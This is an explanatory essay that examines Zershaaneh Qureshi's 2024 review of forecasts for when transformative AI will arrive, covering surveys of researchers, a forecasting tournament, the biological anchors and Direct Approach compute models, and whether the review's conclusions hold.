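# Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2024 review of forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

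## What did the review compare, and what dates did it find?

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI capable of changing society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who work on AI safety and governance call a forecast of when it will arrive a timeline. Zershaaneh Qureshi's *Timelines to Transformative AI* compares 23 sources of these forecasts, including surveys of researchers, a forecasting tournament, the opinions of well-known individuals and two quantitative models. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, published the long post in a series by its AI Clarity team. It appeared on 26 March 2024 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and on LessWrong, a related site for writing about reasoning and AI.

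Convergence Analysis aims at a safe and flourishing future for humanity in a world with transformative AI (TAI). Its AI Clarity programme studies how AI might develop through scenario planning, which Convergence Analysis describes as a tool for exploring and preparing for a range of possible outcomes. Timelines are one input to that work. If TAI arrives within a decade, society has little time to adapt, and slow remedies are of little use. In an earlier post, *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x risk*, the team argued that timelines should determine research priorities. It preferred TAI as a milestone because the term has a wide but well-defined scope, concerns effects on society, and does not depend on any particular form of AI.

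In the Convergence Analysis review, Qureshi counted transformative AI (TAI) as having arrived once a system able to transform society works in a laboratory, even if it isn't widely used until decades later. Few of the sources forecast TAI by that name. Many forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and others forecast human-level AI or "high-level machine intelligence". Qureshi let all of these stand in for TAI, reasoning that reaching any of them would mean that TAI had arrived or was very near. The review similarly uses "median prediction" for both the middle answer when each respondent names one date and the date by which a source gives a 50% chance of arrival.

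### How Qureshi chose the sources

The AI Clarity team drew up a first list of forecasts, and Qureshi added to it while writing, as far as time allowed. Qureshi did not claim that the review was complete and ended the post with a list of further reading. In the LessWrong version, that reading list includes Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a quantitative model that the comparison omits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had rated Davidson's model the best of the "outside-view" forecasts it reviewed. The two models that Qureshi compared have medians of 2033 and 2052, while Davidson's has a median after 2100. Including it would have made the model-based forecasts look much less alike.

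A commenter on the Convergence Analysis post questioned the choice of individual forecasters, mainly because it leaned towards people known to effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong). Members of these groups are much more willing than sceptics to put numbers on their beliefs. The commenter also asked whether Qureshi had listed every prediction to hand or vetted them for notability, and found it odd to see the economist Robin Hanson next to leading AI researchers, despite broadly agreeing with Hanson.

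Qureshi replied that the method was to start with well-known people, search for any date each had given in the last few years, look for gaps, and repeat. The first pass leaned heavily one way. Qureshi, then new to AI safety, had first come across the people most worried about near-term danger, suspected that this was the reason, and went looking for sceptics. Qureshi included Hanson because his arguments had drawn some attention and because, unusually for a sceptic, he had given a rough number. Qureshi added that the sources do not carry equal weight, and that personal views in particular count for less than expert surveys or models.

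This is a better response to the charge of carelessness than to the charge of skew. Hanson's figure dates from 2019, and one old forecast cannot represent sceptics who never named a year. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, two AI researchers who reject short timelines, are listed as "Distant (unspecified)" in Qureshi's table, so any comparison of medians leaves them out.

### The dates

The surveys of AI researchers are the largest body of evidence in the comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted, had published in at least one of six leading AI venues the year before. The survey's main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human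 workers". The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When researchers were asked the same question a year earlier, the date for a 50% chance was 2060.

Older surveys asked about less capable AI. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about AI that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about AI that could do 90% of economically relevant tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the researchers newly contacted for the 2019 survey gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2060.

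Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013. They too used the term HLMI, but according to the questionnaire in the 2025 online copy of *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they meant a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". Qureshi gave the number of participants as 550. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports 170 respondents, only 29 of them from a list of the hundred most-cited authors in AI, so 550 is probably the number of people invited. Specialists in AGI were the most likely to reply, and they may well have favoured early dates. The less demanding definition and the makeup of the sample partly explain why the oldest survey in the set has the earliest median.

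Qureshi also included two polls of the public, one of 1,099 Americans by the Sentience Institute and one of 2,000 British adults by the polling firm Public First, and the running forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In the American poll, the median respondent expected AGI in 2025 but both human-level AI and superintelligence in 2028, which suggests that the respondents did not use these words as researchers do.

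Qureshi divided individuals into those who take a short timeline seriously, meaning they see at least a 5 or 10% chance of transformative AI within about 15 years, and those who reject it. The first group includes Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who write on risks from advanced AI; the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton; and heads of AI companies such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio had earlier expected human-level AI to take "decades to centuries". Qureshi noted that company heads may gain financially from talking up the pace of progress, but also that their predicted dates are partly targets.

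All these forecasts are judgement-based, meaning that people made them without an explicit model. The two model-based forecasts estimate how much computing power TAI would need and when developers will have it. Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates the computing power needed from biology, while Epoch's "Direct Approach" estimates it from the measured performance of language models.

| Source | Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
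|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | HLMI, same wording | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2060 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | 50% by 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 90% of economically relevant tasks | 50% by 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions | 50% by 2040 |
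| Sentience Institute, US public | 2023 | AGI | Median 2025 |
| Public First, UK public | 2023 | AGI | Median 2030–2039 |
| Metaculus | Feb 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2041 |
| Metaculus | Feb 2024 | AGI | 50% by 2031 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2021 | TAI | 50% by 2060 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2022 | TAI | 50% by 2040 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Human-level AI | 90% confident of 5–20 years |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | Human-level AI | About 50% in 2–3 years |
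| Robin Hanson | 2019 | Human-level AI | Over a century away |
| Biological anchors | 2020 | TAI | 50% by 2052 |
| Direct Approach | 2023 | TAI | 50% by 2033 |

### The tournament and the superforecasters

One source in the Convergence Analysis review pitted two sorts of expertise against each other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-range forecasting questions) and 80 specialists in long-term catastrophic risks estimated the chances of various global dangers. For AGI the organisers needed an event that a judge could settle, so they asked for the probability that "Nick Bostrom believes that AGI exists" by three dates. These were the median answers in the final round:

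| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| Domain experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| General existential-risk experts | 10% | 48% | 90% |

Forecasters in the tournament didn't have to give a date for a 50% probability, but drawing a straight line between the last two columns gives about 2077 for the superforecasters, 2055 for the domain experts and 2052 for the general experts. Qureshi rightly noted that the experts' figures are close to those of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. But the tournament took place in 2022, when the same survey gave 2060, so its experts expected earlier dates than AI researchers did that year.

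It is hard to say whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that superforecasters have no track record on long-horizon questions, and Qureshi cited an analysis of Metaculus which suggests that forecasting AI accurately may require knowledge of the field. The scoring could not settle the matter either, because the AGI question does not finally resolve until 2100. In the meantime, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers, which tests their understanding of opinion more than of AI. Qureshi thought the disagreement matters less than it seems, since even the superforecasters think AGI is more likely than not this century.

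Qureshi introduced these results by remarking that superforecasters are generally more sceptical of short timelines. Pablo Stafforini objected in the comments that this is true of only some of them. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with many superforecasters among its members, had put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041 and 63% by 2050. (Epoch AI's literature review lists the group's median as 2043.) Samotsvety expected AGI much sooner than both expert groups in the tournament did, so one cannot infer that forecasting skill by itself leads to late dates. But the group also gave more weight to a very long wait. Its 81% by 2100 is below the experts' 87% and 90%, and it did not reach 90% until 2164. Qureshi had not known of the forecast and promised to include it in later work.

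### Why the rows do not line up

Qureshi warned readers of the Convergence Analysis table not to treat it as a direct comparison, and gave five reasons.

The forecasts are for different milestones. The 2023 survey has a median of 2047 for AI doing every task, while Zhang and colleagues' survey has a later median, 2060, for AI doing only 90% of tasks, which is easier. The year of the survey evidently matters more than the wording here, but the only pairs of rows that isolate the effect of either are from questions that AI Impacts and Metaculus each repeated.

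A date can also refer to when a system is developed or when it is adopted. Qureshi read nearly all the forecasts as dates of development. AI Impacts told its respondents to think about development, but people in interviews seldom specify which they mean.

The forecasts also came in different formats. The tournament asked for probabilities by three fixed years, while Müller and Bostrom asked for the years matching three fixed probabilities. Converting one format into the other requires extrapolation, which Qureshi left to Epoch's literature review. The format also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues randomly gave half their respondents each version of the HLMI question, using the same definition of HLMI. Those who named the year for a 50% chance put it 17 years ahead on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50% only after 34 years.

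Some forecasters gave no probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, gave no median date, but said that AGI could take three years or fifteen and that he did not really see it taking fifty.

The last obstacle is aggregation, the rule for turning many forecasts into one. Müller and Bostrom took the median answer at each probability, and the figures Qureshi quotes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues come from the same rule. AI Impacts instead fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, so that respondent *i* has a probability F*ᵢ*(*t*) of arrival by year *t*, and then averaged the curves:

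F(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F*ₙ*(*t*)]

The survey's "50% by 2047" means that F(*t*) reaches one half in 2047. If one in five respondents sees practically no chance of HLMI this century, the other four-fifths must average 62.5% for F(*t*) to reach 50%. Under the median rule, those doubters would simply count as late answers, and how late would not matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also tried averaging the dates and got much later ones, because very late forecasts pull the average up and no forecast can be earlier than today.

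### Every task or every occupation

The clearest sign of how much wording matters is the gap between answers to two questions in the AI Impacts survey. Besides HLMI, AI Impacts asked some respondents about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The 774 answers on FAOL together gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. In 2022 the medians were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. In 2016 the gap was also more than sixty years, although *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) described the questions as "logically similar".

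Going by the definitions, FAOL should be at least about as likely as HLMI by any given year. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't automate. The two combined forecasts contradict this, so at least one must misstate what AI researchers believe about feasibility, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

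Qureshi kept the FAOL figures in the Convergence Analysis table but gave them little weight. The table also mistakenly repeats the 2022 pair of figures under 2023. The review is about when AI will be developed, and Qureshi guessed that respondents may have estimated when it would be adopted, despite the instruction not to, because "automation" suggests something happening in the world.

The guess is reasonable, and Grace and colleagues offered it in their preprint as one of several possible explanations, based on their experience testing questions. Another was that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Also, before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation likely to be among the last. They may also have pictured physical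 work when they thought of jobs but not when they thought of tasks. In the peer-reviewed version of October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues still cited the differences in the assumption and the preceding questions, but no longer mentioned adoption. In both versions they wrote that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered an explanation similar to Qureshi's, that respondents might expect humans to bar AI from at least one job somewhere, which would be enough to delay "full" automation. The occupations that respondents expected to be automated last fit this explanation poorly. Respondents thinking of law and custom would probably have named judges or clergy, but the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. AI researchers know these jobs firsthand and presumably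 think they are difficult. This is weak evidence that many respondents were thinking about what machines can do, and that going through particular jobs made automation look harder. If so, the later date might be the more considered one.

Another result in the survey supports Qureshi. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they entered it. Extrapolating from the answers, Grace and colleagues got a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But 19 years is probably too short, because each estimate covers a single research area, and a machine that does everything would need even the slowest area to reach human level.

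Qureshi also argued that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as defined, would already be transformative, so a review of transformative AI (TAI) needs only the HLMI answers. If respondents took full automation of labor (FAOL) to mean something stronger, their FAOL dates would be for a milestone reached after TAI had arrived. This is a good reason to choose HLMI as the milestone, but not to trust 2047 as its date, because researchers from the same pool gave 2116 for FAOL, which was defined in nearly the same way.

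## How do the two models in the review arrive at their dates?

Both quantitative models in the review assume the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks will become arbitrarily capable mainly through more computing power. In the version Qureshi used, data and better algorithms also matter, but less. As evidence, Qureshi noted that GPT-3 was far more capable than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, largely because OpenAI trained similar designs with much more compute. People who reject the hypothesis expect scaling to stop working or become too expensive, which would delay TAI until someone develops a new kind of system. Neither model accounts for this delay.

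The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Qureshi wrote mostly about how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with current methods, and little about when developers would have that much compute.

In a comment on the review, a reader argued that availability deserved more attention because politics and investment will account for more of the uncertainty about dates as TAI gets closer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, might greatly increase the supply of chips, an impressive new model might attract much more investment, or an accident might lead to strict regulation. Such reactions tend to reinforce themselves, which makes both very fast and very slow outcomes more likely. Qureshi agreed that the review had concentrated on the requirement and hoped that later work would cover these effects. The comment is also a fair criticism of the models,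 since both get their availability dates by extending past trends.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote her draft report in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. She took the human brain as proof that a transformative system can exist, and used biology to estimate the compute needed to train one. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Cotra said that she pictures one trained model, copied and used everywhere, and treats the date when training it becomes affordable as a proxy for TAI's arrival.

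There is no single way to measure the compute that "trained" the brain. Cotra used six, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability. These are the figures in Qureshi's table, in order of compute:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | FLOP | Weight | Total weight up to this amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | As much computation as a child's brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% | 5% |
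| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% | 25% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% | 65% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, but only as many parameters as the genome could specify | 10³³ | 10% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | As much computation as evolution used | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |

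The lifetime anchor is the easiest to reproduce. Cotra's median estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain does roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP during childhood, close to the figure in the table. Ahuja and Schmidt explain in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* that the evolution anchor covers the computation done by all animals. This is much broader than Qureshi's description of it as the computation done over human evolution.

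The three neural network anchors have most of the weight. For these, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, after considering how existing designs compare with animals. From the proportions of existing networks she estimated that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. This is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, then calculated the training compute as

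training FLOP = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*ᵅ)

where *F* is the FLOP per second needed to run the model, *P* is the number of parameters, and *H* is the horizon length in seconds. The horizon length is roughly how long it takes to find out how well an action has turned out. The term in brackets is the number of such periods the model must learn from, with *K* and α describing how the need for data grows with the number of parameters.

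A model that answers customer service calls has a horizon of minutes at most, because the effects of a bad reply are soon clear. Skills that natural selection shaped over whole generations might have a horizon of years. Everything else is multiplied by *H*, so a horizon a thousand times longer needs a thousand times the compute. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

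The running total passes 50% at 10³³ FLOP, so the medium-horizon and genome anchors largely determine the median date. But the figures in Qureshi's table are lower than those in Cotra's report, which gives medians of about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP for the neural network anchors, depending on the horizon. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists Cotra's medians as 10²⁸ for the lifetime anchor and 10³², 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ for the three horizons. Part of the difference may be that Cotra reduced the probability of low amounts of compute, which developers had already used without producing TAI. The median of her distribution is therefore probably somewhat above 10³³.

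The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors seriously underestimate the requirement, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, an explainer on which she gave detailed feedback. That 10% has no dates attached, so the forecast could not exceed 90% by any year, however much compute became available.

Cotra projected three trends to turn her compute estimates into dates. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, while higher spending and cheaper hardware increase how much developers can buy. For algorithms, she relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress towards TAI, partly because researchers can optimise directly for an image benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built.

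With these projections, the model gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP. If the median requirement is 10³³ FLOP, compute, adjusted for better algorithms, must roughly double every year for 32 years to reach it by 2052.

Cotra gave most of her attention to the compute requirement, as Matthew Barnett pointed out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her as writing that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and attributes most of the model's later error to that input. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament differed substantially from Cotra in their projections of hardware costs, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency.

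Qureshi nevertheless thought the result fairly robust, citing a test that the blogger Scott Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The test assumes much slower growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency, and puts all the weight on one anchor at a time. The median still falls between 2030 and 2070 for every anchor except the long-horizon and evolution anchors. Qureshi wrote that Cotra did not weight these two heavily, but together they have 25% of the weight, more than the short-horizon anchor. The test also only slows the trends, so it cannot show how much earlier TAI might arrive if growth were faster.

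### Does biology tell us anything about machines?

One objection is that nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, let alone how much evolution performed or how much of that contributed to intelligence. Evolution also produced millions of species that have nothing to do with human intelligence. Better biology might correct these estimates, but Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to comparing machines with biology at all. Machines use energy very differently from humans, and Yudkowsky expects them to use computation differently as well. If so, we can infer little about how much computation a machine needs from how much a brain needs. Alexander gave the example of aeroplanes, which do not fly by flapping their wings.

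Cotra's defenders can reply that her model already covers this through algorithmic progress. If machines turn out to need much less computation than brains, one can enter a higher rate of progress so that the requirement falls faster. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and rejected it because a new method might use computation in a qualitatively different way, which no adjustment to a smooth curve would capture. Qureshi took him to mean that progress may be discontinuous, with a sudden gain in efficiency at an unpredictable time, and noted that this objection would then count against any quantitative model of AI development.

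On this reading, the objection is a reason to distrust 2052 as a central estimate, but not to expect TAI later. People adopt a new method when it works better than the old one, so an unforeseen breakthrough would make TAI arrive sooner. Someone who expects TAI later needs a different argument, such as that scaling will stop working or that the anchors are all too low. Cotra set aside a 10% probability for the anchors all being too low.

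### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's model, described in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), starts from the premise that "indistinguishability implies competence" rather than from a comparison with the brain. If an expert cannot tell a model's work from a skilled human's, the model must be at least as good at the task. The reverse is false, since a program can play Go very well without playing like a human. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the training needed. Training a model to pass for a human should be enough, but less training might also be.

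They chose the task of writing scientific papers because they think automating science is the most likely way for software alone to transform society. A hypothetical judge reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time to decide whether a human or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows exactly how likely each writer would be to produce each token. Every token shifts the odds a little, and the judge stops at 90% confidence.

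Suppose the judge starts with even odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the judge has to gather ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence (nats, the unit for natural logarithms). If the model imitates humans so well that each token supplies only 0.01 nats on average, an ideal judge needs

2.2 ÷ 0.01 = 220 tokens

or about a page of text at most. Allowing for the one time in ten that the judge stops at the wrong answer lowers the average to about 176, but the simpler figure will do here.

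Real judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence in each token by a "slowdown factor". With a factor of 50, the judge in the example needs 50 × 220 = 11,000 tokens. A worse judge takes longer to tell the model from a human, so the model needs less compute to qualify as transformative.

Qureshi's review and a follow-up post disagree about this step. According to the review, the scaling law gives the number of tokens that a human judge needs, and the slowdown factor converts it into a lower number for an ideal judge. In May 2024, Elliot Mckernon and Qureshi described the reverse in Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting*, where the law gives the number for an ideal judge and the factor raises it for a human. The follow-up is right, because Barnett and Besiroglu derive the formula for "an ideal predictor" and then introduce the slowdown to represent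 humans. The difference matters because the transformative threshold applies to human judges, and setting it for ideal judges instead would greatly increase the compute required.

The threshold started from the length of a scientific paper. Epoch AI put the average at 5,600 tokens, based on 8.4 pages of 500 words, so the model in the example would pass as human for nearly two papers. But the default range in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, or nearly four papers. The model in the example would fall short of that median.

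A scaling law then converts tokens into compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

where *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens it trained on. (This α is a different constant from Cotra's.) Barnett and Besiroglu interpret *E* as the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms measure how far the model still is from imitating the text perfectly, and their sum is the evidence per token that an ideal judge can use.

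Both terms shrink slowly. With DeepMind's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and compute split optimally between parameters and data, the evidence per token is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. A developer needs about three million times the compute to fool a judge for ten times as many tokens. The relationship is a straight line only on logarithmic scales, although Barnett and Besiroglu describe it as linear.

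Epoch AI then forecast when developers would have enough compute, much as Cotra did. The largest training run of 2023 cost an estimated $61 million, and in the model spending grows from there until it approaches a small share of world output. The starting estimate for algorithmic progress again comes from image recognition. Epoch AI also adjusted the compute requirement by lowering the probability of amounts near 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers had already used without producing TAI. Because the method gives an upper bound, it also moved the estimates closer to 10²⁵, so that a requirement of 10³² FLOP, for example, became 10³⁰. The model gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033.

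### Objections to the Direct Approach

Two readers of Barnett's introductory post, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, objected that writing like a scientist is not the same as doing science. One argued that most science requires looking at the world, and that text may not contain the patterns a model would need to learn. The other pointed out that an important paper goes beyond earlier papers, so a perfect imitator might only rehash what is already known. Barnett answered that language models already write original poetry, and that he was trying to predict when they will reason reliably over long texts. He said he had not defended the assumption that TAI would soon follow and found it questionable himself, which is a large concession because the model's output is a date for TAI.

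The scaling law is also weak support for such a long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues measured it on general internet text, not scientific papers. Epoch AI replied that similar laws hold for many kinds of data and that scientific writing is unlikely to be much harder to learn, but agreed that better data would help. Qureshi added that developers may run out of good text. Believers in scaling expect synthetic data or self-play to make up the shortfall, in which case progress might slow only somewhat.

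Others object to using an upper bound as a forecast. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* thought Epoch AI's requirement was too high, because training a system purely to imitate humans is inefficient and developers will probably find something better. Epoch AI's second adjustment partly addresses this objection, but the size of the adjustment is a guess.

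Barnett considered the Direct Approach an improvement on biological anchors, partly because Cotra's estimates of the requirement span more than 20 orders of magnitude. But if the slowdown factor and the threshold are independent, Epoch AI's default ranges for them give his method a spread of about 18 orders of magnitude between the 10th and 90th percentiles, before adjustments. The better argument for his method is that experiments could narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed having volunteers reveal a text word by word until they are 90% sure who wrote it, then comparing them with an ideal judge. Until someone does this, the slowdown factor comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Barnett himself thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting TAI.

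### How far the dates move

Mckernon and Qureshi changed the two least certain inputs in the interactive model and recorded the median date. The third column of the table, calculated from DeepMind's scaling law before Epoch AI's adjustments, helps explain their results.

| Input | Median date for TAI | Typical compute required |
|---|---|---|
| Default: slowdown factor of 6.6 to 433 | 2033 | – |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2039 | About 300 times more |
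| Threshold ten times longer | 2057 | About 3 million times more |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 | About 100 million times more |

None of these values seemed wildly implausible to Mckernon and Qureshi. Changes in the other direction had much less effect, because the model takes into account that TAI had not yet arrived. The earliest median they found was 2025.

Convergence Analysis also ran Epoch AI's separate Python notebook, which gives a median of 2054. They suspected that the notebook uses different estimates of the slowdown factor and the threshold, and considered the interactive model more faithful, but the notebook let them change the scaling law. In April 2024, Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI had tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit and concluded that the published formula did not match the data. With the corrected values, the notebook's median moves to 2044, mainly because β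 rises from 0.28 to 0.37, which means that models gain more from additional data. The median requirement falls from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. Including five data points that Epoch AI had left out as outliers brings the date forward to 2040.

These results make it hard to attach much meaning to the gap of about 20 years that Qureshi notes between the two models' dates. That gap, from 2033 to 2052, is smaller than the 24 years that a longer threshold adds to the Direct Approach's date, or the 43 years that better judges add. With the notebook's original settings, the dates are only two years apart. They are that close only because compute becomes available faster in the notebook, which offsets a median requirement about a thousand times the 10³³ FLOP in the middle of Qureshi's table for biological anchors.

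A reader of the follow-up objected to its description of the difference between the models as "just two decades". Qureshi replied that reasonable changes to the inputs of Epoch AI's Direct Approach move its median by decades, so the models may be closer than they look. But the same changes can move that median to 2076, well past Cotra's date, so the 20-year gap depends largely on the default values Epoch AI chose.

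## How does the review reconcile the forecasts, and does its reasoning hold?

Qureshi did not combine the forecasts into a single probability distribution. The review argues from their overall pattern, in five steps:

1. Most recent median predictions fall 10 to 40 years ahead. Some experts think TAI could be centuries away, so this is a notable amount of agreement.
2. In the last few years many forecasters have moved to earlier dates, and Qureshi found no notable expert who had moved substantially the other way.
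3. If the scaling hypothesis is right, more computing power could bring TAI fairly soon.
4. Forecasting AI is unreliable, so nobody should base an important decision on any one date or distribution.
5. Short timelines are still plausible enough to deserve research and preparation, and people who are unsure should lean towards preparing for them.

### Counting the medians

Qureshi wrote that "a majority", and later "the large majority", of recent medians fall ten to forty years after the review's publication, between 2034 and 2064. The review gives no count.

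The count below takes the latest forecast from each person or group in Qureshi's table. It uses HLMI rather than FAOL, as Qureshi preferred, and the American public's answer for AGI. It treats a single expected date as a median and counts the three tournament groups separately, using the straight-line dates given earlier. It excludes six people who named no date or only called a range plausible, which leaves 19 forecasts.

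| Median | Forecasts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2034 | Sentience Institute (2025), Dario Amodei (2025–26), Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (2028), the futurist Ray Kurzweil (2029), Metaculus (2031), Direct Approach (2033) | 6 |
| 2034 to 2064 | Müller and Bostrom (2040), Cotra (2040), AI Impacts (2047), general existential-risk experts (2052), biological anchors (2052), domain experts (2055), Zhang and colleagues (2060), Karnofsky (2060) | 8 |
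| After 2064 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2068), superforecasters (2077), Hanson (over a century) | 3 |
| A range that crosses 2034 | Bengio (2028–2043), Public First (2030–2039) | 2 |

Eight of the 19 forecasts are in the band, or ten if both ranges belong there. The count is 10 of 25 if we include every figure in the table, with repeated surveys and FAOL, or 12 with the two ranges. Recent forecasts fit less well, since only four of the 13 made since 2022 are clearly in the band and six give earlier dates.

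The table supports the claim that most forecasters expected TAI within 40 years, since 16 of the 19 medians fall before 2065. It doesn't show that most medians fall 10 to 40 years ahead. The forecasts agree less than Qureshi thought, but most of the medians outside that range are earlier, which strengthens the case for preparing.

A band of medians can also make the forecasts look more certain than they are. Biological anchors has its median in the middle of the band, but leaves a 22% chance that TAI will not have arrived by 2100.

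### Platt's Law and the uneven trend

Forecasts may agree because forecasters share a habit. Platt's Law is the observation that for decades people have put advanced AI about 30 years away. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) used it to criticize Cotra's model, whose median was 32 years away when she wrote. Using a quantitative model does little to prevent this habit if the inputs are very uncertain, because the model's builder may unknowingly choose values that give a familiar answer. Qureshi found that over a third of the specific medians were 20 to 40 years after the date of the forecast.

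The law has some historical support. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. (Language models largely drafted the report, a broad survey of methods for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers directed and checked it.) As evidence, they cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed 95 old predictions and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues caution that the dataset is limited.

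The forecast distance to TAI has shrunk over the years, whereas under Platt's Law it would stay roughly constant. The median for HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. On Metaculus the distance to AGI fell from 18 years to seven between February 2023 and February 2024. Biological anchors also seems to have put the date too late, unlike the failed forecasts of the past, which were too early. Its date in the 2050s is now implausibly late, according to Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky's broader point, that "timing this stuff is just plain hard", does not depend on the law, and he expects AGI sooner than the law would suggest.

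Over a longer period, the forecast dates do not move steadily in one direction. The oldest survey of researchers has the earliest median, Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and the AI Impacts median moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Qureshi could not tell whether the recent change would last or was the kind of optimism that has come before each "AI winter", a period of disappointing results and low confidence. Hanson saw no difference in principle between the current boom and earlier ones.

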